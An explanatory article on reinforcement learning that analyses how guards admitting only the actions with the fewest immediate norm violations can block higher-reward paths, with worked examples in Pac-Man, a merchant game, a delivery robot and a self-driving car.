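# Why guards that pick the action with the fewest norm violations can block good paths in reinforcement learning

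## How a fewest-violation guard works

A fewest-violation guard is a filter between a trained reinforcement learning agent and its environment. In each state, it permits only the actions that immediately violate the fewest norms, and the agent takes the permitted action with the highest expected reward. Because the guard counts violations one state at a time, it can block a path that would earn more reward than the permitted path and violate the same number of norms or fewer over the whole run.

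### States, rewards and Q-values

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and adjusts its behavior. Its environment is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states s, a set A(s) of actions available in each state, a reward R(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s,a,s′) that the action leads to state s′. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) uses the arcade game Pac-Man. Each state records the positions of Pac-Man and two ghosts, and whether the ghosts are "scared", meaning Pac-Man can eat them. The actions are moving north, south, east or west, and stopping. The reward is the change in score, with 10 points for a food pellet, 200 for a scared ghost, 500 for clearing the maze and minus 1 for each move.

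A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each state. Always choosing the largest immediate reward makes a poor policy, because accepting less now may lead to much more later. The agent instead needs the Q-value, written Q(s,a), which is the total future reward it expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Later rewards usually count for less in this total. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If an agent knows the Q-values of the best policy, the best action in any state is the one with the highest Q-value.

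Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in a 1989 doctoral thesis, finds those values without any prior knowledge of the probabilities P. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′ by action a, it corrects its estimate:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s,a) + α · [R(s,a) + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)]

The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. Suppose Q(s,a) is 4, the move earns a reward of 1, the best action in the next state has a Q-value of 10, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The reward plus the discounted future value is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the new estimate is 7, halfway between 4 and 10. During training, the agent sometimes tries a random action so that it doesn't settle too early on a mediocre strategy. After training, the Q-values stay fixed and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. The guard is applied to this trained agent, whose Q-values reflect the game's score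 but not the norms.

### Norms and how agents break them

A norm is a rule about what an agent ought to do, ought not to do or may do, and the agent can break it. Unlike a wall in the maze, a prohibition on eating ghosts does not stop Pac-Man unless somebody builds a mechanism to enforce it.

Neufeld's (2023) TU Wien dissertation, *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divides norms into regulative and constitutive ones. Regulative norms are obligations, prohibitions and permissions, usually with a condition attached, such as an obligation to lock the door at night. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, such as not to speed. A weak permission is the absence of a prohibition, while a strong permission is an explicit exception to one, such as allowing an ambulance to pass a red light. A permission cannot be violated, so it affects a guard only when it overrides a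 prohibition that would otherwise apply.

Constitutive norms, also known as counts-as norms, have the form "in context C, A counts as B". They link abstract terms to things a machine can observe. For example, a hospital system may prohibit violating patient privacy. Opening file X breaches that prohibition only if a counts-as norm classifies this as violating patient privacy. A guard that checked only the prohibition would miss the breach.

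Some norms, called contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only once an agent has broken another norm. The standard example is a puzzle that the philosopher Forrester published in 1984: you ought not to murder, but if you do murder, you ought to murder gently. The second norm ranks the ways of breaking the first without excusing any of them. A guard needs such a ranking in a normative deadlock, a state in which every available action breaks at least one norm.

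The dissertation covers obligations that apply whenever their condition holds, such as wearing a helmet while cycling. It leaves out obligations to bring something about eventually, such as doing the shopping when your spouse asks. This restriction makes this kind of guard simple to build, because the guard can test each state-action pair separately.

### From state labels to permitted actions

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, divides methods for making agents follow norms into top-down methods, which are based on reasoning from explicit norms, bottom-up methods, which penalize the agent for forbidden behavior while it learns, and hybrids of the two. Top-down methods are transparent but work poorly in large and uncertain environments. Bottom-up methods can handle those environments, but there is no guarantee of what the agent has learned. A guard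 uses elements of both by putting a logic engine on top of a learned policy, but Neufeld does not consider it truly hybrid because the engine and the agent work independently of each other.

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced this guard, the Normative Supervisor, in the 2021 paper *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. It sits inside the agent's control loop, after the component that works out the current state and before the policy. At every step it receives the state and the list of possible actions, and returns a shorter list.

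The guard first translates states and norms into logic. Each state has labels, such as "scared ghost" or the coordinates of Pac-Man. A front-end translator turns every label that applies into a fact and, where the full set of labels is known, adds the negation of every label that does not apply. A back-end translator turns the norms into rules of defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligation in which contrary evidence can overturn a conclusion. The logic has strict rules, which hold without exception (a sparrow is a bird), defeasible rules, which hold by default (a bird flies), and defeaters, which block a default without proving the opposite (a penguin might not fly). Obligations and prohibitions become defeasible rules, strong permissions become defeaters, and counts-as norms usually become strict rules. The rules are ranked to settle direct conflicts. If one norm requires p and a higher-ranking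 one requires not-p, only the higher-ranking norm applies.

The translator also adds non-concurrence constraints, as Neufeld (2022) calls them in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*. The agent can take only one action at a time, so an obligation to take one action must also prohibit all the others.

The open-source theorem prover SPINdle then derives what follows. To prove that p is obligatory by default, it needs a rule for p whose conditions all hold. For every rule for not-p, either the conditions must fail or a stronger applicable rule must defeat it. In the original version, the supervisor removed each action that SPINdle could prove was prohibited, and the policy chose the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

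One example is the "vegan" version of Pac-Man, in which eating ghosts is against the norms. Pac-Man stands at cell (2,3) and a scared ghost at (2,5), two cells to the north. Under a counts-as rule, the ghost is within range of a northward move. The norm base contains a prohibition on eating ghosts and a linking rule that if a scared ghost is in range to the north and eating ghosts is forbidden, then moving north is forbidden too. SPINdle proves the prohibition on moving north, and the supervisor removes that move from the list. The ghost might have moved away before Pac-Man arrived, but Neufeld and colleagues deliberately treat any move that could reasonably end in a violation as a violation. This norm base is therefore already somewhat cautious before the guard counts any violations.

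### When every action breaks something

Sometimes the filter leaves no permitted action. For example, when Pac-Man is in a corridor with a scared ghost on either side, even stopping is forbidden. In such cases, the supervisor falls back on the LesserEvil algorithm. Neufeld and colleagues based it on the economy principle, which they trace to Kumārila, a seventh-century author of the Indian Mīmāṃsā school. Under this principle, when commands of the Vedas conflict, one should prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

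For each possible action, LesserEvil adds to the facts the assumption that the action is obligatory. A fact defeats any default rule that contradicts it, so the assumption defeats the norms against that action, while norms in its favor are still applied. SPINdle logs which rules it applied and which were defeated. An action's score is the number of applied rules minus the number of defeated ones, and the supervisor returns the actions with the highest score.

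In the vegan game, Neufeld and colleagues added a contrary-to-duty obligation that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so standing still. This had the intended effect in one deadlock, where a scared ghost stood directly east of Pac-Man and another just around the corner to the northwest. Moving east or west now broke two norms where stopping broke only one, so the supervisor recommended only stopping.

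The score is the number of norms an action satisfies minus the number it breaks, so it can favor an action with more violations. An action that satisfies four norms and breaks two scores 2, while one that satisfies two and breaks one scores 1. Neufeld acknowledges in the dissertation that there is no general proof that this version of LesserEvil picks the actions with the fewest violations; whether it does depends on how the designer encodes the counts-as norms.

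### What counts as a violation

The original filter could exclude an action only by proving that the action itself was prohibited, so designers had to rewrite counts-as norms as chains of prohibitions. This rewriting works for prohibitions but fails for obligations that an agent can meet in more than one way.

*Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) shows the breakdown with a computer game, the Travelling Merchant. The merchant gathers wood and ore and carries them to a market, past areas where bandits attack. One norm obliges a merchant under attack to negotiate, and handing over the inventory (the action "unload") counts as negotiating. If singing also counts, and the designer encodes these counts-as norms as chains of obligations, the duty to negotiate yields a duty to unload and a duty to sing. Since the merchant can do only one thing at a time,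 each duty forbids the other action, and the logic derives a conflict where there is none.

The remedy is for the supervisor to assume that the agent has taken the action and then check for violations, instead of checking whether the norms forbid the action. A violation exists whenever the prover can show that something is obligatory but cannot show that it is the case. Neufeld gives two examples: if you ought not to spend money, spending it is a violation, and if you ought to buy milk, not buying it is one. The definition covers omissions because the prover only has to fail to show that the duty was fulfilled, without having to prove that the agent neglected it. Once the facts include the merchant's singing or unloading, the prover can show "negotiate", and the violation disappears.

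The violation count V(s,a) is the number of such violations when the agent takes action a in state s. (V does not mean the value of a state here, as it usually does in reinforcement learning.) To compute the count, the supervisor adds the action to the facts, runs SPINdle, and counts the basic statements in the theory that are provably obligatory but not provably true.

Under this definition, a norm defeated by a permission or a higher-ranking norm adds nothing to the count, because it produces no provable obligation. The algorithm also counts statements rather than the norms behind them, so two norms that demand exactly the same thing add one violation between them, while two differently worded duties that fail together add two. V(s,a) therefore equals the number of norms broken only if each norm in force makes a separate demand, and a designer can raise or lower the count by splitting or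 merging norms.

### One rule for both cases

The filter and the fallback now look like separate procedures. With the new count they collapse into one. Write G(s) for the permitted set, the actions that the guard leaves to the policy in state s. By design, G(s) contains the actions with no violations if there are any, and otherwise the actions with the fewest. Neufeld proves that in either case

G(s) = the actions a in A(s) for which V(s,a) is smallest.

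Together, the filter and its fallback always return the actions with the fewest violations. If at least one action has no violations, the filter returns all such actions, and no count can be lower than zero. If every action has at least one violation, the state is a deadlock, and the fallback returns the actions with the smallest count by definition. The dissertation contains the matching result for the algorithm itself, which is that the revised LesserEvil returns only actions with fewer violations than every action it leaves out.

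The guarded agent then takes the action in G(s) with the highest Q-value. This is a lexicographic ordering, in which no gain on a lower-ranked aim can make up for any loss on a higher-ranked one. Q-values only break ties between actions with equal violation counts. The guard excludes any action with even one violation more than the minimum, however high its Q-value. Since every state has at least one action and some action must attain the minimum, G(s) is never empty, and the agent can always act.

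### A state worked by hand

Put the merchant in a dangerous area, under attack, with wood in its inventory. It can fight, try to escape or unload. The norm base is the one that Neufeld calls "pacifist":

- Stay out of dangerous areas.
- When in a dangerous area and under attack, negotiate.
- Under attack, unloading counts as negotiating.

Suppose that training has left the agent with Q-values of 9 for fighting, 6 for trying to escape and 4 for unloading.

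The first norm has no condition and nothing contradicts it, so SPINdle proves that being out of danger is obligatory. Both conditions of the second norm are among the facts, so negotiating is obligatory as well. The guard then checks each action against these two duties. The merchant is in the dangerous area whatever it does, so all three actions violate the first duty. Fighting and trying to escape also violate the second, because no rule yields "negotiate" for either action. If the merchant unloads, the counts-as norm yields "negotiate", which fulfils the second duty.

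| Action | Q-value | Out of danger? | Negotiates? | V(s,a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 9 | no | no | 2 |
| Escape | 6 | no | no | 2 |
| Unload | 4 | no | yes | 1 |

Every action violates at least one norm, so this is a deadlock. Only "unload" has the smallest count, 1, so the guard permits only that action and the merchant gives up its wood, although fighting has more than twice the Q-value. The first norm adds one violation to every action's count, so only the contrary-to-duty obligation affects the choice. If singing also counted as negotiating, the guard would permit both unloading and singing, and the merchant would take the one with the higher Q-value.

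One step earlier, the merchant is in a safe cell with the dangerous area to the east and open ground to the north. The norm base above does not stop it from walking east. The merchant is not in danger yet, so neither move violates the duty to stay out of danger, and both have a count of 0. For the guard to act in time, the designer has to link the dangerous area to the move that leads into it. Neufeld's dissertation does this with a derived prohibition on entering danger and counts-as norms of the form "with a dangerous area to the east, moving east counts as entering danger". Moving east then has a count of 1 and moving north a count of 0, so the guard allows only the move north. With these norms, the guarded merchant behaved as intended on the test map. It unloaded in the one dangerous area it could not avoid and took the safe way around the next.

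### Why designers choose such a guard

A designer can attach the guard to an existing agent without retraining it, and can later replace one set of norms with another without changing the Q-values. Neufeld and colleagues point out that when designers instead enforce norms through penalties during training, even a small change in a norm requires retraining the policy from scratch. The guard also needs no model of the environment beyond the current labels and a few facts about what actions do. In this respect, the dissertation contrasts the guard with shields, which are safety filters that designers compute in advance from knowledge of the agent and its surroundings.

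The second advantage is legibility. The norms are in a list that a lawyer or an auditor can inspect with some help, and the counts-as norms record the reasons behind them. For example, a ban on violating patient privacy, plus a statement that opening file X violates it, shows why opening the file is forbidden, which a bare ban on opening it would not. The logic also handles exceptions, conflicts and contrary-to-duty obligations, which are hard to express as a single numerical penalty. Readability has limits in practice, because somebody has to translate each norm correctly, and the guard enforces a mistranslated norm just as strictly as a correct one.

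Speed used to be a drawback of the method. On an ordinary laptop, Neufeld and colleagues found that SPINdle took an average of 1.1 milliseconds to draw its conclusions in the vegan game, and that evaluating a deadlock took 45.6 milliseconds. The revised definition of a violation requires more computation in ordinary states, because the prover has to run once for each action instead of once for each state. Neufeld largely removed the problem by computing the counts beforehand. An algorithm goes through every combination of the labels in the norms, works out V for each action and stores the results in a table. Building the table for the merchant took 484 milliseconds and only had to be done once. In a training run of 3,000 episodes, using the table instead of the prover cut the time from about 4,540 milliseconds to 21. If the norms change, the table has to be rebuilt, which is still much less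 work than retraining an agent. However, the number of combinations doubles with each additional label in the norms.

The last reason is that the guard leaves a record. The supervisor can log every conclusion SPINdle draws, and whenever it finds no compliant action, it saves a report with the state, the possible actions and the lesser evil it recommended. An investigator can feed the saved state back into the supervisor to reproduce the decision. Neufeld and colleagues used these reports to repair the norm base for a "vegetarian" game, where only blue ghosts were off limits. From the reports, they identified four spots in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply. They added a norm that steered Pac-Man away from those spots when a ghost was near, and violations fell to zero.

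That success was small, because Pac-Man had eaten only one blue ghost in 100 games before the repair. In the later batches of 1,000 games, after more training, it ate none with or without the extra norm. In the vegan tests, the guard did not lower the share of games that Pac-Man won. The violation reports make deadlocks easy to find and study, but they cover only what the labels and norms can express. In one case, Pac-Man and a blue ghost entered the cell of a power pellet, which makes ghosts scared, at the same moment, and Pac-Man ate the ghost. The ghost had not been scared when Pac-Man chose its move, so no norm applied and the guard found no violation. The supervisor also writes no violation report when it removes a good action and a compliant one remains. To catch those cases, a designer has to record the discarded actions and their Q-values, which the supervisor never receives.

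## How looking one step ahead blocks a better route

Suppose a delivery robot at a fork can reach a customer's door by crossing a lawn, which takes two steps, or by following the road, which takes five. One norm prohibits robots from driving on grass, so the robot commits a violation on the first step of the lawn route and none after that. Another norm requires it to stay a metre away from parked cars, which it cannot do where the road is narrow. The first step along the road violates no norm, but there may be narrow stretches further on. Let k be the number of these stretches. On the road, the robot commits no violations if k is 0, one at step 3 if k is 1, and one at each of steps 3 and 4 if k is 2. After the fork it has only one available move in each state, so it cannot avoid these violations or turn round.

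The robot gets a reward of 10 for arriving and −1 for each step. To keep the sums simple, the discount factor is 1, so later rewards count in full. The lawn route returns 10 − 2 = 8 and the road returns 10 − 5 = 5. Suppose the robot has learned exactly these Q-values. Without a guard, it would cross the lawn.

The fewest-violation guard compares V(fork, lawn) = 1 with V(fork, road) = 0 and permits only the road. Neither count includes k, so the guard would make the same choice if the road had twenty narrow stretches. The Q-values have no effect either, because only one action remains. At step 3 the robot is in a normative deadlock, and the guard permits its only move. The guard's violation report covers this deadlock but not the fork, where the robot still had an alternative.

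Neufeld notes that an agent confined to the permitted set may take an action that complies now but leads to more violations later. Alcaraz makes the same criticism and adds that it is sometimes better to commit a violation immediately, because avoiding it can make a worse one unavoidable. Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, also criticize the guard for ignoring violations by future actions, and they plan several steps ahead instead. Neufeld and van Berkel (2026), in *Normative Narrator*, replaced the original theorem prover with a solver for another kind of logic program and added explanations of the guard's decisions. Their guard still passes on only the actions with the fewest violations in the current state, so the problem remains.

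A designer who knows the road can fix this by adding a norm by hand, like the norm against entering danger that the merchant's map needed. If a norm prohibits entering a narrow stretch, and taking the road counts as doing so, then V(fork, road) rises to 1. The two actions tie, and the robot takes the lawn because it has the higher Q-value. The fix works only while the designer's knowledge is right. On a day when the road is clear, the robot would cross the lawn needlessly.

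### Three kinds of blocked path

How bad the guard's choice is depends on k.

| k | Road (guard's choice) | Lawn (blocked) | Effect of the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | reward 5, 2 violations | reward 8, 1 violation | less reward, more violations |
| 1 | reward 5, 1 violation | reward 8, 1 violation | less reward, equal violations |
| 0 | reward 5, 0 violations | reward 8, 1 violation | less reward, fewer violations |

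With k = 2, the blocked path across the lawn is better for both compliance and the task, so even someone who cared only about compliance would want the robot to take it. With k = 1, it is no worse for compliance and earns 3 points more, so anyone who gives the task any weight should prefer it. There is a real trade-off only with k = 0, where the lawn route earns 3 more points but adds one violation.

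In the first two cases, the guard fails by its own standard, a lexicographic ordering that puts compliance first and reward second. If the guard applied this ordering to the totals for the whole run, the robot would take the lawn at k = 2 because that route has fewer violations, and at k = 1 because the violations tie and the reward is higher. The problem is that the guard applies the ordering to each step's violations separately, not the ordering itself.

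### Avoidable loss

Avoidable loss is the extra reward available to the best policy that breaks no more norms over the whole run than the guarded agent does. Write J(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π, N(π) for its expected number of violations over the run, counting each breach separately, and g for the policy that the agent follows under the guard. Then

avoidable loss = max { J(π) : N(π) ≤ N(g) } − J(g)

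The result is never negative, because g itself is one of the policies in the comparison. At the fork it works out as follows:

- With k = 2, the guarded robot commits 2 violations. The lawn route commits 1, so it qualifies, and the loss is 8 − 5 = 3.
- With k = 1, the guarded robot commits 1 violation. The lawn route also commits 1 and still qualifies, so the loss is again 3.
- With k = 0, the guarded robot commits none. The lawn route no longer qualifies, the road is the best that remains, and the loss is 5 − 5 = 0.

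Avoidable loss counts only the lost reward that the agent could have earned without weakening compliance. It does not count violations that the guard adds, so k = 2 and k = 1 get the same score even though k = 2 is worse. Reports of avoidable loss should also give the number of added violations.

When violations depend on chance, a small change in probability can sharply change the avoidable loss. Suppose the road has one narrow stretch, and cars are parked there with probability q. The expected number of violations is q on the road and 1 on the lawn. If q is 1, the avoidable loss is 3. If q is 0.99, the avoidable loss is 0, because the lawn route exceeds the allowance by 0.01 violations. Taking the lawn only some of the time also exceeds the allowance, because any chance of taking it raises the expected count above q. So a guard can have no avoidable loss and still give up 3 points to avoid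 0.01 expected violations. Whether this trade is sensible is also a question when k = 0.

### When the road is clean

With k = 0, the case for the guard is that a reward can't justify breaking a binding norm, so the robot should accept losing 3 points to obey it. The designer who set 10 for arriving and −1 for each step was describing a fast delivery and did not account for damage to the grass. The size of the loss also depends on how the rewards are scaled. If the designer doubled every reward, the robot would behave as before, but the loss would grow to 6 points while the damage to the lawn stayed the same. Alcaraz distinguishes ethics, where an agent often balances moral values against its task, from normative systems, where it normally has to comply. No reward, however large, excuses a violation. Alcaraz also warns against turning violations into deductions from the reward, because if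 the reward has no upper limit, a large enough reward can always outweigh the deduction.

The case against the guard is that some norms are minor, yet V(s,a) adds 1 for driving on grass just as it does for driving into a pedestrian. Because the ordering is strict, the guard will give up any amount of return to avoid a violation. If the road were 500 steps long, the guard would still choose it, for a return of −490 instead of 8. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) describes a related failure when designers rank norms strictly against one another. If every course of action carries some risk of breaking a top-ranked norm, the agent can end up ignoring its task and all the lower norms to avoid even a slight increase in that risk.

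Alcaraz concedes that some people will find a strict ordering too strict, and offers a version with a tolerance margin. In one grid-world test, a taxi could shorten its trip by crossing a single pavement tile, which a norm prohibited. Only the agent with a tolerance of one violation took the shortcut, and it earned more reward. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) presents a framework in which agents reason about penalties for non-compliance. One reason is that people also break cultural norms and even regulations, and policy makers may want to simulate that. Neufeld accepts that a task may sometimes be so important that the agent must pursue it despite violations, and says the method cannot yet do this.

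Both arguments have merit, but they concern the norms and how much each one matters. A guard that could foresee the whole run would also take the clean road, so k = 0 is no evidence against counting violations one step at a time. If the designer thinks robots may cross the lawn in some circumstances, the norm base is the natural place to specify this. A strong permission for urgent medical deliveries would reduce V(fork, lawn) to 0, and the Q-values would then select the lawn. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* has a similar example, in which a parent speeds to get a dying child to hospital. A norm that requires speeding in such an emergency outranks the speed limit, so there is no reason to punish the driver.

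Permissions are a limited remedy because the designer has to think of each exception in advance and because a permission cancels the violation entirely. Making a norm still apply but matter little would take some system of weights or priorities. Until the designer has chosen one, the honest way to report the case is to give an avoidable loss of 0 and, separately, the 3 points lost by obeying the norm.

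### When the guard adds no violations

Whether a guard adds violations depends on the part of the future that it leaves out. Let W\*(s) be the fewest expected violations that any policy can achieve from state s to the end of the run. It satisfies

W\*(s) = min over a of ( V(s,a) + E[W\*(s′)] )

Here s′ is the next state, and E[W\*(s′)] is the average of W\* over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The sum in brackets is the expected number of violations if the agent takes action a now and then keeps violations as low as it can. The guard minimizes only the first term.

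The guard adds no violations if every action it permits, in every state the agent can reach, also minimizes V(s,a) + E[W\*(s′)].

To see why, suppose the run has a fixed maximum length and work backwards from its end. At the last step, a permitted action commits the fewest violations possible because nothing follows it. One step earlier, any permitted action minimizes the violations now plus the fewest possible afterwards, and the agent achieves that later minimum because its last action is also permitted. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, so the expected total from the start equals W\*. This doesn't depend on Q-values, so it holds however the policy ranks the permitted actions.

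The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because permitting an action that leads to trouble does no harm if the policy never picks it. But the policy would avoid that action only by luck, since Q-values that reflect only the task contain no information about the trouble ahead.

At the fork, W\* is 0 after the first step onto the lawn and k after the first step along the road, so the totals are 1 + 0 = 1 for the lawn and 0 + k = k for the road. When k is 0 or 1, the road minimizes the total and the condition holds. When k is 2, the condition fails, and the guarded robot commits 2 violations where 1 would have been enough.

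With k = 1, the condition holds and the robot still loses 3 points. Both routes have a total of 1, so they tie on compliance and the Q-values should decide between them. The Q-values would favor the lawn, but the guard has already removed it because the lawn's violation comes first. In general, the condition ensures that every action in the permitted set G(s) minimizes the total, but G(s) can leave out other actions that also minimize it, including the most rewarding one.

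Protecting the reward as well requires the stronger condition that G(s) contains exactly the actions that minimize the total. Any policy with the fewest possible violations over the run must choose from these sets in every state it reaches. The best policy under such a guard is therefore also the best of the policies with the fewest violations, and its avoidable loss is 0.

The fewest-violation guard meets even the stronger condition in one common situation, when the agent's present action does not affect the violations it will face later. E[W\*(s′)] is then the same for every action in a given state, so minimizing V(s,a) also minimizes the total. For example, a norm might limit how loudly the robot may announce itself. The volume it chooses now does not change which streets it will meet later, so the guard needs to examine only one step. Norms about where the robot goes are different, because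 its current position determines its later options.

Discounting later violations as if they were rewards can distort estimates of W\*. Alcaraz advises a discount factor of 1 for violations when runs are finite, so that distant but inevitable ones keep their full weight. In the fork example, a discount factor of 0.9 makes a violation at step 3 count as 0.9² = 0.81 and one at step 4 as 0.9³ = 0.729. At k = 1, the road then scores 0.81 against 1 for the lawn, so the road seems better instead of tied. At k = 2, the road scores 1.539 and the lawn is still better. But if the discount factor falls below about 0.755, the road scores less than the lawn at k = 2 as well, and choosing by the discounted count repeats the guard's mistake.

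Neufeld's expected non-compliance count resembles W\*, but it discounts later steps and counts the steps with any violation rather than the norms broken at each. If both of the road's violations fell on the same step, they would count as one non-compliant step. A policy that minimizes this measure can still break more norms than necessary.

### When the Q-values are to blame

At the fork, the robot's Q-values were correct, but the guard permitted the wrong set of actions. An agent can also lose reward when the permitted set is fine but the policy ranks the actions in it badly. This happens because the agent learned its Q-values without the guard, so they don't account for blocked actions.

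*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* gives the standard example. A self-driving car is following a road that runs through private property, where it is not allowed to drive. The guard intervenes only when the car reaches the property, so the car has to turn back and find another way. Choosing a lawful route from the beginning would have been more efficient.

With the same rewards as before, a car at a junction can take a private road to its destination in three steps, one to the entrance and two beyond it, for a return of 7. A public detour takes five steps, for a return of 5. Neither first step breaks a norm, so the guard permits both, and the car heads for the private road because it has the higher Q-value (7 versus 5). At the entrance, driving on would commit one violation and turning back would commit none, so the guard makes the car turn back. If the car then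 takes the detour, it commits no violations but uses 1 + 1 + 5 = 7 steps and earns 3. The best policy without violations earns 5, so the avoidable loss is 2.

Even that figure holds only if the car's state records that the road is closed. If the state records only the car's position, the Q-values are still 7 and 5 when it returns to the junction, so it sets off for the private road again and goes back and forth until the run ends. Engineers have seen such behavior in practice. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of control systems in which a policy that did not account for its safety filter kept attempting unsafe actions and triggering the filter, which caused an oscillation known as "chattering".

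Neufeld later changed the example so that the road to the private property is one-way. At the entrance, the car can either trespass or reverse illegally. Each action breaks one norm, so the guard permits both. Neufeld attributes both this deadlock and the wasted trip to the separation between guard and policy, since a car that had planned with the norms in mind would have avoided the road.

### What retraining under the guard can cure

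An obvious remedy is to train the agent again with the guard switched on, still for the task reward alone. In Q-learning this requires one change to the update rule. When the agent estimates the value of the next state, it should take the maximum only over the actions that the guard permits there:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s,a) + α · [R(s,a) + γ · max over a′ in G(s′) of Q(s′,a′)]

The change matters if training starts from the old Q-values. Driving on from the entrance had a Q-value of 8, and the car never corrects that estimate because the guard never lets it drive on from there. If the maximum still ran over all actions, the approach to the private road would keep its Q-value of −1 + 8 = 7.

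Retraining with the right maximum solves the problem on the two-way road. Let v be the value of being at the junction. Driving to the entrance and back reduces the return by 2 and leaves the car back at the junction, so the approach is worth v − 2 and can never be the best choice. The detour is worth 5, so v is 5, the approach drops to 3, and the car takes the detour at once. The avoidable loss falls from 2 to 0.

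Retraining does not change what the robot does at the fork. The guard permits only the road, so the robot never tries the lawn during training, and its Q-value for the road was already correct. However many more runs it completes, it still earns 5 and commits k violations.

The one-way road belongs with the fork because the guard permits the wrong set of actions in both, although Neufeld presents it as an extension of the wasted trip. In the deadlock at the entrance, the guard no longer blocks the private road. Driving on earns more than reversing, so the car trespasses, reaches its destination in three steps and earns a reward of 7. Retraining on the task reward confirms that this route earns the most. The car has learned that the guard permits a violation once no lawful move is left. While the guard's error at the fork is to block an action it should permit, its error at the junction is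 to permit the approach, which leads to one violation, even though the detour leads to none.

| Case | Before retraining | After retraining | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, k = 2 | reward 5, 2 violations | reward 5, 2 violations | loss of 3, one added violation |
| Fork, k = 1 | reward 5, 1 violation | reward 5, 1 violation | loss of 3 |
| Private road, two-way | reward 3, 0 violations | reward 5, 0 violations | nothing |
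| Private road, one-way | reward 7, 1 violation | reward 7, 1 violation | one added violation |

The one-way road has no avoidable loss, because no policy earns more than 7 with one violation or fewer. The only harm is the added violation. To avoid it, the agent would have to learn about violations as well as rewards. Neufeld's merchant, when trained this way, breaks a norm early to avoid breaking more later.

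Oh and colleagues prove that retraining is enough when the agent has what they call a perfect safety filter. They study hard safety constraints, where certain failures must never happen. A perfect filter uses the largest set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever, and overrides an action only if it might take the agent out of that set. They show that an agent that learns the best policy for an environment with this filter, and then runs with the same filter, earns as much reward in the long run as the best safe policy. In their experiments on standard safety benchmarks, the filtered agents committed no violations during training and ended up matching or beating unfiltered ones. They also caution that a filter that is stricter than necessary can limit the agent's reward.

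The theorem does not cover norms that an agent may have to break, but the fewest-violation guard can still be compared with a perfect filter if every violation counts as a failure. On the two-way private road, the guard behaves exactly like a perfect filter. It lets the car approach, since the car can still turn back, and stops it at the entrance. This is why retraining works there. On the one-way road, a perfect filter would block the approach at the junction, because the car cannot avoid a violation once it has set off. The fewest-violation guard cannot do this. At the fork with k = 1 or 2, every route contains a violation, so the robot starts outside the safe set and the theorem does not apply.

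Experiments suggest that badly ranked Q-values can account for much of the loss. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* tested agents on a miniature Pac-Man game with one ghost, a five-by-three grid, and a norm that in effect prohibited eating the ghost. An ordinary Q-learning agent won 68.5% of its games without the guard and 46.6% with it, and its average score fell from about 442 to 25. A second agent had also learned during training to avoid violations. Under the same guard, it won 86.3% of its games, averaged 448 points, and ate almost no ghosts. The guard permits both agents the same actions in any given state, so the difference of 40 percentage points must come from what they had learned. One likely reason is that the ordinary agent had learned to chase scared ghosts for their 200 points, and the guard stopped it only at the last moment. The comparison does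 not directly test retraining under the guard, because the second agent learned from penalties instead.

Neufeld and van Berkel tested their guard on a taxi that must deliver passengers but head for safety if a hurricane develops. The taxi delivered its passenger in 98% of 100 episodes without the guard and 55% with it. The guarded taxi sometimes waited so long in a safe place that time ran out. Over the same episodes, the average number of violations, summed over the four norms, fell from about 20 with no guard to about 14 with it. Some of the drop in deliveries comes from obeying the norms, so the full drop overstates the avoidable loss. The rest could come from the permitted sets or from Q-values that the taxi learned without the guard. Retraining the taxi under the same guard would help to separate these two causes, because any avoidable loss that remained would have to come from the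 permitted sets.

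## Why more norms tighten the guard

With a single norm in force, most actions usually violate nothing, so the guard permits nearly all of them and the agent chooses among them by Q-value. Each added norm can make the violation counts of two actions differ. As the counts spread out, fewer actions share the lowest one, which leaves the agent fewer to choose from.

### A toy calculation

Suppose a state has 5 actions, n norms apply, and each norm independently forbids each action with probability 0.1. Real norms are not independent, so the figures illustrate a mechanism but do not predict how any particular guard will behave.

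Let p(k) be the probability that an action breaks exactly k norms, and T(k) the probability that it breaks k or more:

p(k) = C(n,k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9ⁿ⁻ᵏ

T(k) = p(k) + p(k+1) + … + p(n)

C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k norms out of n. The guard permits an action with count k only if the other four actions all have counts of k or more, which happens with probability T(k)⁴. Summing over k gives the probability that the guard permits any one action, and five times that is the expected size of the permitted set:

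expected size of G(s) = 5 · Σ p(k) · T(k)⁴

In a normative deadlock, all five actions break at least one norm. A single action avoids all n norms with probability 0.9ⁿ, so

probability of deadlock = (1 − 0.9ⁿ)⁵

With one norm, the expected size is 5 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1⁴), or almost exactly 4.5, and the probability of deadlock is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. With ten norms, the first three terms of the sum are 0.3487, 0.0697 and 0.0009, and the rest are negligible. The total is 0.4193, so the expected size is 5 × 0.4193, or about 2.1.

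| Norms in force | Expected size of G(s) | Chance that G(s) has only one action | Chance of deadlock | Chance that two given actions tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.00045 | 0.00001 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.17 |

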